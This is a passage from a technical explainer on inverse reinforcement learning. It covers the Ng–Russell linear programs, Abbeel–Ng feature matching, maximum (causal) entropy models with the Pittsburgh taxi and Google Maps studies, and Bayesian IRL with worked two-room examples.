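and maximizes the sum, over the sampled states, of the smallest p(x) in each. A state with a margin of 3 and another with a margin of −1 together score 3 − 2 = 1. The factor of 2 is another heuristic. With it, the algorithm accepts a violation only if the change that causes it adds more than twice as much to the margins elsewhere. The problem remains a linear program, because p(x) is always the smaller of x and 2x.

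### Learning from recorded trajectories

The first two algorithms require the demonstrator's complete policy. In practice, an observer usually has only recordings of what the demonstrator did on some occasions. Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from such recordings. It also needs a way to simulate any policy in the environment and a reinforcement learning method that can find a good policy for any reward.

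The algorithm first adds up each feature along each recorded trajectory, with the usual discounting, and averages the totals over the recordings. Weighting these averages by w₁, …, w_k gives an estimate of what the demonstrator's behaviour is worth from the starting point. It then runs a loop, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* lays out step by step:

1. Start with one randomly generated policy as the only candidate.
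2. Simulate each candidate and estimate its discounted feature totals.
3. Solve a linear program for the weights that make the demonstrator look as good as possible compared with the candidates. The objective is the sum of p(x) over the candidates, where x is now the demonstrator's estimated value minus the candidate's.
4. Find the best policy for the resulting reward and add it to the candidates.
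5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or once the reward seems satisfactory.

Each new candidate does well under the current reward, so its behaviour can show what is wrong with that reward. If the algorithm rewards a driver for speed alone, the next candidate will drive too fast. The linear program must then find weights under which the demonstrator scores higher than that candidate too, for instance by putting a negative weight on near-collisions.

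Suppose the two-room world has one feature for being in each room. A demonstrator who always goes to A has feature totals of 9 for A and 0 for B. If the first candidate policy chooses a room by coin toss, its totals are 4.5 for each. The linear program maximizes p(4.5w_A − 4.5w_B) and returns weights of 1 for A and −1 for B, the same extreme answer as before. The best policy for these weights is to go to A, as the demonstrator does, so further rounds change nothing.

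Larger problems take much more computation because every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. In a 2024 lecture at Brown University, *Learning From Observing Behavior*, computer scientist Ron Parr called the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

### The experiments

Ng and Russell tried each of their three algorithms on a small simulated problem. The programmer Shaz-5 has rerun all three experiments and describes the settings in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

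The first was a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and tries to reach the upper-right one, where it stays. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The algorithm received the optimal policy and the transition probabilities. In Shaz-5's rerun, the recovered reward came close to the true one. The Gradient reproduces plots from the original paper showing that the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ increases.

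The second was the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until it reaches the top. Ng and Russell modelled the reward as a function of position alone, using a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped curves. Shaz-5 found that the result captured the structure of the true reward. No method could have done much better from behaviour alone, because different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if the car stays at the top for good, adding 1 to every reward gives 0 on the way and 1 at the top, and the same behaviour remains optimal under discounting.

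The experiment for the third algorithm replaced the grid with a continuous square with sides of length 1. Each move took the agent 0.2 in its chosen direction, plus noise. The goal was the corner region where both coordinates were at least 0.8, and the reward was 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent could leave the goal, unlike in the first grid. The features were two-dimensional bell curves. Shaz-5 describes the solutions only as reasonable.

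These experiments show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold. A program supplied the behaviour, so it was close to optimal. In both grids only the goal gives a reward, and algorithms that prefer simple reward functions are likely to find one of this kind.

Zhu and colleagues reran the first algorithm on a larger, 16 × 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move, which gives 1,024 inequalities for 256 unknown rewards. With λ = 2 and R_max = 100, the computation took 1.65 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards, which is 1 for a perfect match up to scale, was 0.85. The best policy for the recovered reward matched the demonstrator's in 94% of the squares. The constraints make the demonstrator's action optimal in every square but allow ties, so in the remaining 15 or so squares another action was probably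 just as good under the recovered reward.

### When the demonstrator slips

The Ng–Russell algorithms depend on the demonstrator being optimal. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research.

Suppose someone visits room A nine times and room B once. If every choice was optimal, the rooms must be equally good, because visiting B is optimal only if b is at least a. The visits to A alone would imply only that A is at least as good as B. A single mistaken visit to B therefore changes the conclusion, and no number of further visits to A can change it back.

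Zhu and colleagues consider a more realistic case, an animal that pursues several goals in turn. Its choices conflict if one reward has to explain all of them, and the program is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They therefore split the record into segments and fitted a separate reward to each. In a simulated game, a snake chased a target that moved 48 times, and the method found every target. However, the researchers told the program when the target moved, which an observer of a real animal would have to work out.

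Another repair is to penalise violations of the inequalities instead of forbidding them. The version in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives every inequality its own slack variable, the amount by which the demonstrator may fall short of the required margin in that state. This keeps a single mistake from determining the inferred reward. But the method does not model how people make mistakes, so it cannot be used to calculate how likely a given mistake was.

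Ng and Russell's third algorithm also tolerates inconsistent behaviour better, because it works with averages. With nine visits to A and one to B, the demonstrator's feature totals are 8.1 and 0.9. The loop still returns weights of 1 and −1, as it does for someone who goes to A every time, and it does so whether the observer has watched one trip or a thousand. Someone who receives only the reward cannot tell how consistently the demonstrator chose A, how many trips were observed, or whether the demonstrator dislikes a room with a reward of −1 or just likes the other room more.

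## Matching the demonstrator's feature counts, and the maximum entropy model

For someone who wants a robot to drive like a particular person, the reward matters only as a way to produce that behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can imitate the demonstrator without finding the right reward, as long as its behaviour produces the same feature totals as the demonstrator's. This removed the need to choose among rewards, but different ways of behaving can produce the same totals, so the program still had to choose among those. The maximum entropy method, published four years later, makes that choice by assigning probabilities to the different ways of behaving.

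### Feature expectations

Feature expectations are Abbeel and Ng's name for the discounted feature totals that a policy π produces on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here φ(s) is the list of k feature values in state s, so μ(π) is a list of k numbers. The reward is again a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(s), so the policy's expected reward is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected reward under any weights, including the demonstrator's unknown weights.

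The demonstrator who visits room A nine times in ten has totals of 8.1 for A and 0.9 for B. A robot that rolls a ten-sided die at the start, and goes to B only on a 1, has the same totals. Both therefore earn 8.1a + 0.9b on average, whether the demonstrator much prefers A, doesn't care, or prefers B and usually chooses the wrong room.

Near matches are nearly as good. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. If the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

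|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Matching is also necessary if the guarantee is to cover every possible reward. A robot with the wrong total for one feature would earn a different amount from a demonstrator who cared only about that feature.

### The max-margin loop

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng used almost the same loop as Ng and Russell's third algorithm. It starts from a random candidate policy and alternates between finding weights that favour the demonstrator and adding the best policy for those weights to the candidates. To choose the weights, Ng and Russell's algorithm adds up the demonstrator's leads over all the candidates, while Abbeel and Ng's maximizes the smallest lead, t, using weights of length at most 1. The loop stops when t is at most ε.

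Because the length of the weight vector is limited, finding the weights requires a quadratic program rather than a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses the same calculation to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which doesn't need a quadratic programming solver and converged slightly faster in their tests.

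In the two-room world, suppose the first candidate is again the coin toss, with totals of 4.5 and 4.5. The best weights are about 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, which put the demonstrator ahead by 5.1. The best policy for these weights always goes to A and has totals of 9 and 0. The demonstrator's totals, 8.1 and 0.9, lie on the line between the two candidates' totals, so no weights can put the demonstrator ahead of both. The loop stops because the largest possible lead is zero.

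The program then looks for the mixture of candidate policies closest to the demonstrator. In this example, the robot chooses once at the start, following the "always A" policy with probability 0.8 and the coin-toss policy with probability 0.2. Overall, it goes to A 90% of the time, as the demonstrator does.

We can't infer what the demonstrator wants from the weights in the final round. Only weights that give both rooms the same reward achieve a lead of zero, and they would mean that the demonstrator doesn't care where they go. The robot still matches the demonstrator's performance. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations, and that the algorithm may never recover the true reward.

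The mixture reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes, so if the visits to B were slips, the robot will make them too. Alternatively, a person can pick one of the candidates. Whatever the true weights are, at least one candidate does as well as the demonstrator to within ε. In the example, "always A" does better than the demonstrator if A is the better room, and the coin toss does better if B is. But the person has to judge which behaviour is good, which the demonstrations were supposed to show.

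### Bounds and experiments

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1−γ)ε))

In practice the program has to estimate μ_E from recordings. To come within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

recordings. Both bounds depend on the number of features and neither depends on the number of states. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state.

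The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks with one feature each. About one block in ten had a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction, and the discount factor was 0.99. According to the formula, about 100,000 recordings would be enough to come within a tenth of the largest possible total with 95% probability. In the experiment, a few were enough to approach the demonstrator's performance, so the bound is very loose.

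Copying the demonstrator's action in familiar squares and moving at random elsewhere took far more recordings than the algorithm did. Two other methods used a single rule for each block and never performed as well, because the demonstrator's best move varies within a block. When the researchers gave the algorithm only the features of the blocks that had rewards, it needed even fewer recordings.

In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, which included avoiding collisions and hitting as many cars as possible. The car was faster than all the other traffic and could not slow down, so avoiding a crash sometimes meant leaving the road. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane.

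After thirty rounds the researchers picked a policy by inspection, and in every case it resembled the demonstration, though sometimes only loosely. In the style that sought collisions, the human driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the program spent 32%. The weights mostly made sense, although the theory guarantees nothing about them. The weight on collisions was negative in the careful style and positive in the style that sought them. When the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, the weight on collisions was 0.009, compared with 0.813 for the middle lane. Since nobody had specified a true reward, the researchers could not score the results.

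Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, kept the margin but dropped the goal of matching feature totals. Their method looks for weights under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative, by a margin that grows as the alternative strays further from the demonstration. It allows violations of this margin but penalizes them. In each round, a fast route planner finds the best route on the current map of costs, adjusted to make straying more attractive. The program then corrects the weights by comparing that route's features with the demonstrator's. The method can learn one set of weights from demonstrations on several maps. From a single example route on a satellite image, it learned to follow roads in a new area, and from a different example it learned to stay hidden among trees. It works best when some reward makes the demonstration clearly better than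 all the alternatives, but Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there is often no such reward when the demonstrator is imperfect.

### Choosing among matching behaviours

Very different behaviors can produce similar feature totals. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A program could roughly match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, when it drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. This program does about as well as the driver if the driver's reward depends only on these two features, but it is useless for predicting the driver's next trip.

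Ziebart and colleagues chose among the matching behaviours using the principle of maximum entropy, which they took from a 1957 paper by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The entropy of a probability distribution is −Σ P log P. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The principle is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits the known facts, because any other would favour some outcomes without evidence.

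Suppose there are three routes to work, which cross zero, one and two bridges, and a driver crosses half a bridge per trip on average. Many distributions over the routes match this average, including these:

| Distribution | No bridge | One bridge | Two bridges | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes the two-bridge route | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Never takes the one-bridge route | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.56 |
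| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.90 |

In the last row, each additional bridge multiplies the probability by 0.434. The exponential pattern is general, and it follows from a short calculation with Lagrange multipliers. Let f_ζ be the feature totals along a path ζ. Attach a multiplier to each feature total that has to match, collect these multipliers in a list θ, and add one more, λ, for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

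−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + λ = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths. The expression θ·f_ζ has the same form as the total reward of a path, so the multipliers can serve as reward weights. In the example, the weight on bridges is log 0.434, or −0.83. The result is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths instead of single actions, with β absorbed into the weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and those with higher rewards are exponentially more likely.

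### Fitting the weights

The log-probability of a recorded path is θ·f_ζ − log Z(θ). The derivative of the first term is f_ζ, and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of the feature totals under the model. If f̃ is the average over the recordings, the gradient of the average log-probability is

f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ

or observed minus expected feature totals. A program can therefore start anywhere and raise the weight of each feature that the demonstrator's paths contain more of than the model predicts. In the bridge example, a weight of zero makes all three routes equally likely, with one bridge expected per trip. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A step of that size lowers the weight to −0.5 and the expected number of bridges to 0.68, and further steps take the weight to −0.83.

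When the gradient reaches zero, the model's feature totals match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the log-probability has no lower local peaks where the search could get stuck.

The remaining difficulty is the sum over paths, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes through the MDP. In a road network with a single destination, the procedure is:

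1. **Backward pass.** Set Z = 1 at the destination. For each road a leading out of a place s, let Z_a be the exponential of the road's reward times the Z of the place at its end, and let Z_s be the sum of Z_a over those roads. Repeat for a fixed, large number of steps, because roads can form loops. Z_s then sums the exponentiated rewards of the paths from s to the destination.
2. **Choice probabilities.** The probability of taking road a from s is Z_a/Z_s.
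3. **Forward pass.** Put a probability of 1 on the starting point and spread it through the network according to the choice probabilities. The total that reaches each place is the expected number of visits. Multiplying by the features there and adding up gives the expected feature totals.

When actions have random outcomes, the algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published only approximates these totals. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) report in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the original researchers confirmed this. Most online implementations had copied the approximation. In Snoswell and colleagues' experiments, an exact version recovered better rewards.

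### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose positions they recorded by GPS for twelve weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips, roughly 30% of which the researchers discarded as too short, too circular or too noisy. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The 22 features measured a route's mileage on each type of road and its number of turns of each kind.

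The researchers fitted the weights to a fifth of the trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. They compared maximum entropy with maximum margin planning, a model that always predicts the fastest route, and the action-by-action Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of a turn depends on the best route available after it.

| Model | Distance shared with the true route | Routes at least 90% correct | Average log-probability |
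|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action by action, likeliest route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other models are statistically significant, but the gap to the best action-by-action result is only one to two percentage points. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences by any of the models. The advantage in log-probability is larger, with maximum entropy assigning a typical route nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action rule did.

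### Label bias

The two probabilistic models differ in how they treat a branching road. Suppose three routes from home to work are equally good. Turning left at the first junction leads to a fork between routes 1 and 2, while turning right leads only to route 3.

Under the action-by-action rule, the best route after turning left is as good as the best route after turning right, so each turn has a probability of 1/2. The 1/2 for turning left is then split equally at the fork, giving routes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of 1/3. This is because Z, computed in the backward pass, sums over all the remaining routes. It is twice as large after the left turn as after the right, so the driver turns left with probability 2/3.

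Researchers who label sequences of words had already encountered this effect, which they call label bias. Probability is divided among routes only at the junction where they separate, so routes through parts of the network with many branches get less. The most rewarding route may therefore not be the most probable. The three routes home may separate at different points and so have different probabilities, even though the roads are the same.

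Ziebart and colleagues aimed this criticism at Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian method and another method that used the same rule. They also objected that such models can have several local optima.

The criticism is mathematically correct, but it is less clear that people behave as maximum entropy predicts. If routes 1 and 2 differ only by a detour around one block, counting them as two separate alternatives to route 3 makes a left turn twice as likely as a right turn because of one extra side street. In the experiment by Bobu and colleagues, adding similar routes on one side of an obstacle drew far fewer people to that side than a Boltzmann rule over whole routes predicted. Neither maximum entropy nor the action-by-action rule accounts for similarity between routes. The action-by-action rule gives a more plausible answer when similar routes happen to share their first turn, but a worse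 one otherwise.

### Random outcomes

In the taxi model, a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. For MDPs with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 multiplying the weight of each path by the probabilities of its transitions. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

An example that Gleave and Toyer simplified from Ziebart's thesis shows how it can fail. A traveller can take a long, safe path to a goal, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and disaster −100, without discounting. The safe path then has a weight of exp(1), or 2.72. The shortcut has a weight of half that, 1.36, when it reaches the goal, and almost zero when it ends in disaster. After dividing by the total, the model predicts that the traveller will take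 the shortcut a third of the time and always reach the goal. No policy can achieve that. Under the formula, the traveller can choose to be lucky for a small penalty, in this case log 2. With strong enough discounting, the shortcut even becomes more probable than the safe path, because it reaches the goal sooner.

Snoswell and colleagues later gave an exact justification for the 2008 formula. Among all path distributions with the right feature totals, the formula gives the one closest to the environment's own transition probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This doesn't solve the traveller's problem, since that distribution may still be impossible for any policy to produce.

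Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved it by changing which entropy to maximize. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions so far, so future luck cannot influence a present choice. Ordinary entropy over paths also counts the randomness of the environment, and maximizing it therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes. With rewards on states, the solution is a softened Bellman equation:

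Q_soft(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s,a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))

The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. The shortcut is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 and the safe path is worth 1, so the model predicts that the traveller will almost never take the shortcut.

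When the environment is deterministic, the equations give the same answer as maximum entropy. A fork with two equally good continuations is worth log 2 more than a road with one, and this bonus keeps the three routes to work at a probability of 1/3 each. Boltzmann rationality, as Ramachandran and Amir use it, has no such bonus, because Q* is calculated as if all later choices will be optimal.

The maximum causal entropy model also has the lowest worst-case log loss when predicting a demonstrator whose true behaviour could be any that produces the observed feature totals. Log loss penalizes a prediction heavily when it gives low probability to what actually happens.

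Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter, using five recordings of imperfect hovering made by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the same features as the noisy recordings. The best controller for the costs that the causal model inferred was at least as good as the demonstrations under the true costs, and often better. That guarantee depends on the quadratic costs used in the experiment. In general, matching feature totals guarantees only the same performance as the demonstrator.

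### Uncertain behaviour, a single reward

All these probabilities describe what the demonstrator might do, but fitting produces a point estimate of the reward, a single list of weights.

Like the output of Ng and Russell's loop, this estimate doesn't reflect how many trips the observer has seen. In the bridge example, one trip with no bridge and one trip with a single bridge give a weight of −0.83, and so do 2,000 trips in the same proportions. The entropy of the predicted routes is also the same, because it measures how unpredictable the driver is, not how uncertain the observer should be about the weight. Penalties on large weights can keep the estimate closer to zero when data are scarce, but they still produce a single estimate. More data won't always identify the reward, because different rewards can give exactly the same path probabilities.

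Yet the model supplies the likelihood that Bayes' rule needs. The two trips are about 1.5 times as probable under a weight of −0.83 as under a weight of zero, which would mean the driver doesn't mind bridges. Twenty trips in the same proportions are about 50 times as probable. An observer who combined these likelihoods with a prior over weights would have a posterior over rewards, which would narrow as trips accumulated.

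Ziebart and colleagues applied Bayes' rule only to destinations. The likelihood of a destination is the probability that a driver going there would have taken the route observed so far. Someone driving west, for example, is probably not heading for the eastern suburbs. The model in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* predicted destinations without a complete list of the possibilities. After a tenth of the trip, its most probable destination was wrong by 11.2 kilometres on average, while the mean of the posterior was wrong by 6.7. Ziebart and colleagues therefore had a posterior over one part of what a driver wants, but they kept the weights on roads and turns fixed at their point estimates.

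### Google Maps

The Google Maps project that Rawat and Rust cite builds on this model. Google's engineers wanted to recommend routes that reflect how travellers weigh arrival time against factors such as tolls and road surfaces. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the trips people take are often the most natural evidence of these preferences.

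*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network had about 200 million states and that training the final model took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. The 16% improvement for cars is relative to travel times with hand-tuned penalties. The share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the one taken rose from about 43% to 50%.

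Barnes and colleagues' algorithm combines three earlier methods. For the first H steps it considers all routes, as maximum entropy does, and beyond that only the best one. With H unlimited it is maximum entropy, with H = 1 it uses the action-by-action rule of the Bayesian method, and with H = 0 it is essentially maximum margin planning. In tests on nine metropolitan areas with a simple linear reward, maximum entropy and the action-by-action rule each matched 45.2% of car routes exactly, and maximum margin planning matched 42.4%. Label bias therefore made almost no difference to the recommended routes. H = 10 gave the best results and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. They suggest that people may compare routes in detail over the next stretch and only approximately beyond it.

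The learned rewards did not always reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a convenient road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The largest model assigned that segment a large positive reward, which offset the error and produced the right route. The rewards also varied by region, and a model trained on Barcelona was about 9% less accurate in Syracuse than one trained on Syracuse.

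For Google, a reward is more practical than a policy because a policy would have to cover every combination of location and destination, while the reward of each road segment can be computed once and stored. When a user asks for directions, a fast search finds the route with the highest total reward. The probabilities over routes are useful during training, but the recommendation depends only on the point estimate of the reward.

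## From prior to posterior: Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The methods so far return a single reward, however little behaviour the observer has seen. Decision analysts already had a way to express uncertainty about what a person wants. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, pointed out that traditional decision theory attaches probabilities to events but treats a person's utilities as known. An analyst therefore has to obtain the complete utility function before giving advice, and cannot use what earlier clients wanted. If utilities are random variables too, the analyst can start from a distribution based on other people's utilities. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used such a distribution to decide which question to ask next and when to stop.

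### Utilities from observed choices

A year later, Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) replaced the questions with observations in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), an Aalborg University student project that builds on the method, describes how it works. The agent faces a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and chance event and has a utility at the end of every branch. The observer knows the tree and its probabilities, and assumes that the agent always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Each observed choice then gives linear inequalities, much like Ng and Russell's, that rule out some utility functions. The observer also supplies a prior over utility functions and uses it to pick a probable one from those that remain.

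This method has a prior but no model of mistakes. Suppose the rewards (a, b) of the two rooms are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), and the observer considers these equally probable. A trip to room A rules out (0, 1) and leaves the other two with probability one half each. Further trips to A change nothing, because they are consistent with both remaining rewards. A single trip to B then permanently rules out (1, 0).

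According to the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Utility Extraction*, methods that assume consistent behaviour can extract only trivial utility functions from inconsistent choices. By that account, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen were the first to describe algorithms that treat the inconsistencies as random deviations from a true utility function.

Decision trees also grow quickly. Ten successive choices between two actions give 1,024 branches, even without chance events, while an MDP may need only a few states to describe the same situation. Hansen and colleagues also mention a restriction from the 2001 paper, that the agent must not be running a similar learning program, because the two could end up predicting each other in an endless loop.

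In *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning*, Price and Boutilier (2003) applied Bayes' rule to sequential problems, but with a different unknown. Their learner combines prior knowledge, its own experience and what it infers from watching an expert. In their earlier *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions*, the learner has its own reward function and does not try to infer the expert's. If the expert walks through a door, such a learner concludes that the door opens but learns nothing about whether the expert likes the room behind it.

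### Why Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, combined a prior over rewards with an MDP and a model of a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Ng and Russell had used heuristics to choose one reward, but Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to identify a single reward, so the result should be a probability distribution over rewards.

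Their example is an MDP with four states, in which the demonstrator keeps returning to state 1. The action it takes there leads back to state 1 with probability 0.4, and to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. State 1 may have a high reward, or the demonstrator may be trying to reach state 2 or state 3 and return to state 1 because it leads there. All three explanations are reasonable, and someone planning for this demonstrator in a new environment would want to know about all of them.

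### The demonstrator and the likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximize total reward, which excludes random exploration. They also assume that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state and does not change over time. The demonstrator may have learned the policy beforehand, but must not still be learning. A driver who avoids a street because of yesterday's accident there violates the second assumption, unless the state includes a record of accidents.

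With a stationary policy, the observed actions are independent once the reward is known, so the observer can multiply their probabilities. For observations O = (s₁, a₁), …, (s_n, a_n), the Boltzmann rule gives the likelihood

P(O | R) = Π_i [exp(β Q*(s_i, a_i; R)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s_i, a′; R))]

where Q*(s, a; R) is the optimal Q-value if the reward function is R. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over rewards:

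P(R | O) = P(O | R) P(R) / P(O)

The likelihood has no factor for states in which the observer has not seen the demonstrator act, so this method, unlike Ng and Russell's first algorithm, doesn't need a complete policy. It can also combine evidence from several demonstrators who share a reward by multiplying their likelihoods, even if their β values differ.

In the two-room world, take β = 2/9 and the same three rewards with equal priors. The probability of going to A is 1/(1 + exp(−2(a − b))), which gives the third column below. After one trip to A, the observer multiplies each prior by that probability and divides by the total, 0.5. After three trips to A, the observer multiplies each prior by the cube of that probability and divides by the new total, 0.27.

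| Reward (a, b) | Prior | Probability of a trip to A | Posterior after one trip to A | Posterior after three trips to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.881 | 0.59 | 0.844 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.119 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| (1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.154 |

A single trip makes (0, 1) improbable. It doesn't change the probability of (1, 1), because the trip has a probability of 0.5 under that reward, the same as the average over all three rewards. Further trips make (1, 1) less probable too, since someone with no preference between the rooms would be unlikely to choose A every time.

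The Bayesian method can also handle the demonstrator who goes to A nine times and to B once. The posterior probability of (1, 0) is 0.975, compared with 0.997 after ten trips to A. Under Ng and Russell's optimality condition, the one trip to B would have forced the observer to conclude that the rooms were equally good.

A different prior can delay these conclusions. If the observer starts out 90% sure that the rooms are equally good, and splits the rest evenly between the other two rewards, three trips to A raise the probability of (1, 0) only from 0.05 to 0.23. Ten trips raise it to 0.94.

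### Choosing a prior

In a real problem each state's reward can take any value in a range, so the prior is a density over lists with one reward per state. Computing P(O) would require an integral with as many dimensions as there are states, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate the posterior by random sampling instead. They consider five priors, the first four of which treat the rewards of different states as independent.

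| Prior | Density for a reward r, up to a constant | Belief about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Constant between −R_max and R_max | Nothing is known except the range |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most rewards are small, and large ones are very rare |
| Laplace | exp(−\|r\|/2σ) | Most rewards are close to zero, with an occasional large one |
| Beta | 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/R_max | Rewards are either low or high, with few in between |
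| Ising | See below | Neighbouring states have related rewards |

Ramachandran and Amir recommend either the Gaussian or the Laplace prior when most states have negligible rewards. The two differ mainly in how much probability they assign to large positive or negative rewards. If both have the same standard deviation, a reward at least four standard deviations from zero has a probability of about 1 in 16,000 under the Gaussian and 1 in 290 under the Laplace. With a Laplace prior, the observer therefore needs much less evidence to accept that one state matters far more than the others.

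The Beta prior is meant for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones. The paper's formula doesn't quite express this, because it is symmetric and puts 20% of states in the top tenth of the reward range and 20% in the bottom tenth. A Beta distribution with unequal parameters could make goal states rare.

The Ising prior comes from a model of magnetism, in which each atom in a lattice tends to align with its neighbours. Its density is proportional to

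exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. With these signs, J has to be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards, and a positive H makes negative rewards more probable. For example, if rewards can only be 1 or −1, J is −0.5 and H is 0, two states with no other neighbours have the same reward 73% of the time. Observing behaviour that reveals the reward of one state then also provides evidence about the states next to it.

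### The missing denominator

The likelihood above includes the sum over actions in the denominator, which Ramachandran and Amir do not handle correctly in their paper. They write the probability of a single action as exp(βQ*)/Z_i, which is right if Z_i stands for the sum. But they then merge all the Z_i and P(O) into one constant. They say this constant is hard to compute but doesn't matter, because their sampling method needs only the ratio of the posterior densities of two rewards.

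P(O) cancels from such a ratio because it is the same for every reward, but the Z_i do not, because they depend on the Q-values and therefore on the reward. For a choice between the two rooms, Z is e² + 1 = 8.39 under (1, 0) and e² + e² = 14.78 under (1, 1). The omission is more than loose notation, since their proof that sampling is fast also uses only the sum of the Q-values.

Without the denominator, a trip to A multiplies the weight of each reward by exp(2a), and a trip to B multiplies it by exp(2b). The results are quite different:

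| Observed trips | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) with the denominator | Without the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| One to A | 0.59, 0.08, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |
| Three to A | 0.844, 0.002, 0.154 | 0.499, 0.001, 0.499 |
| Nine to A and one to B | 0.975, 0.000, 0.025 | 0.119, 0.000, 0.881 |

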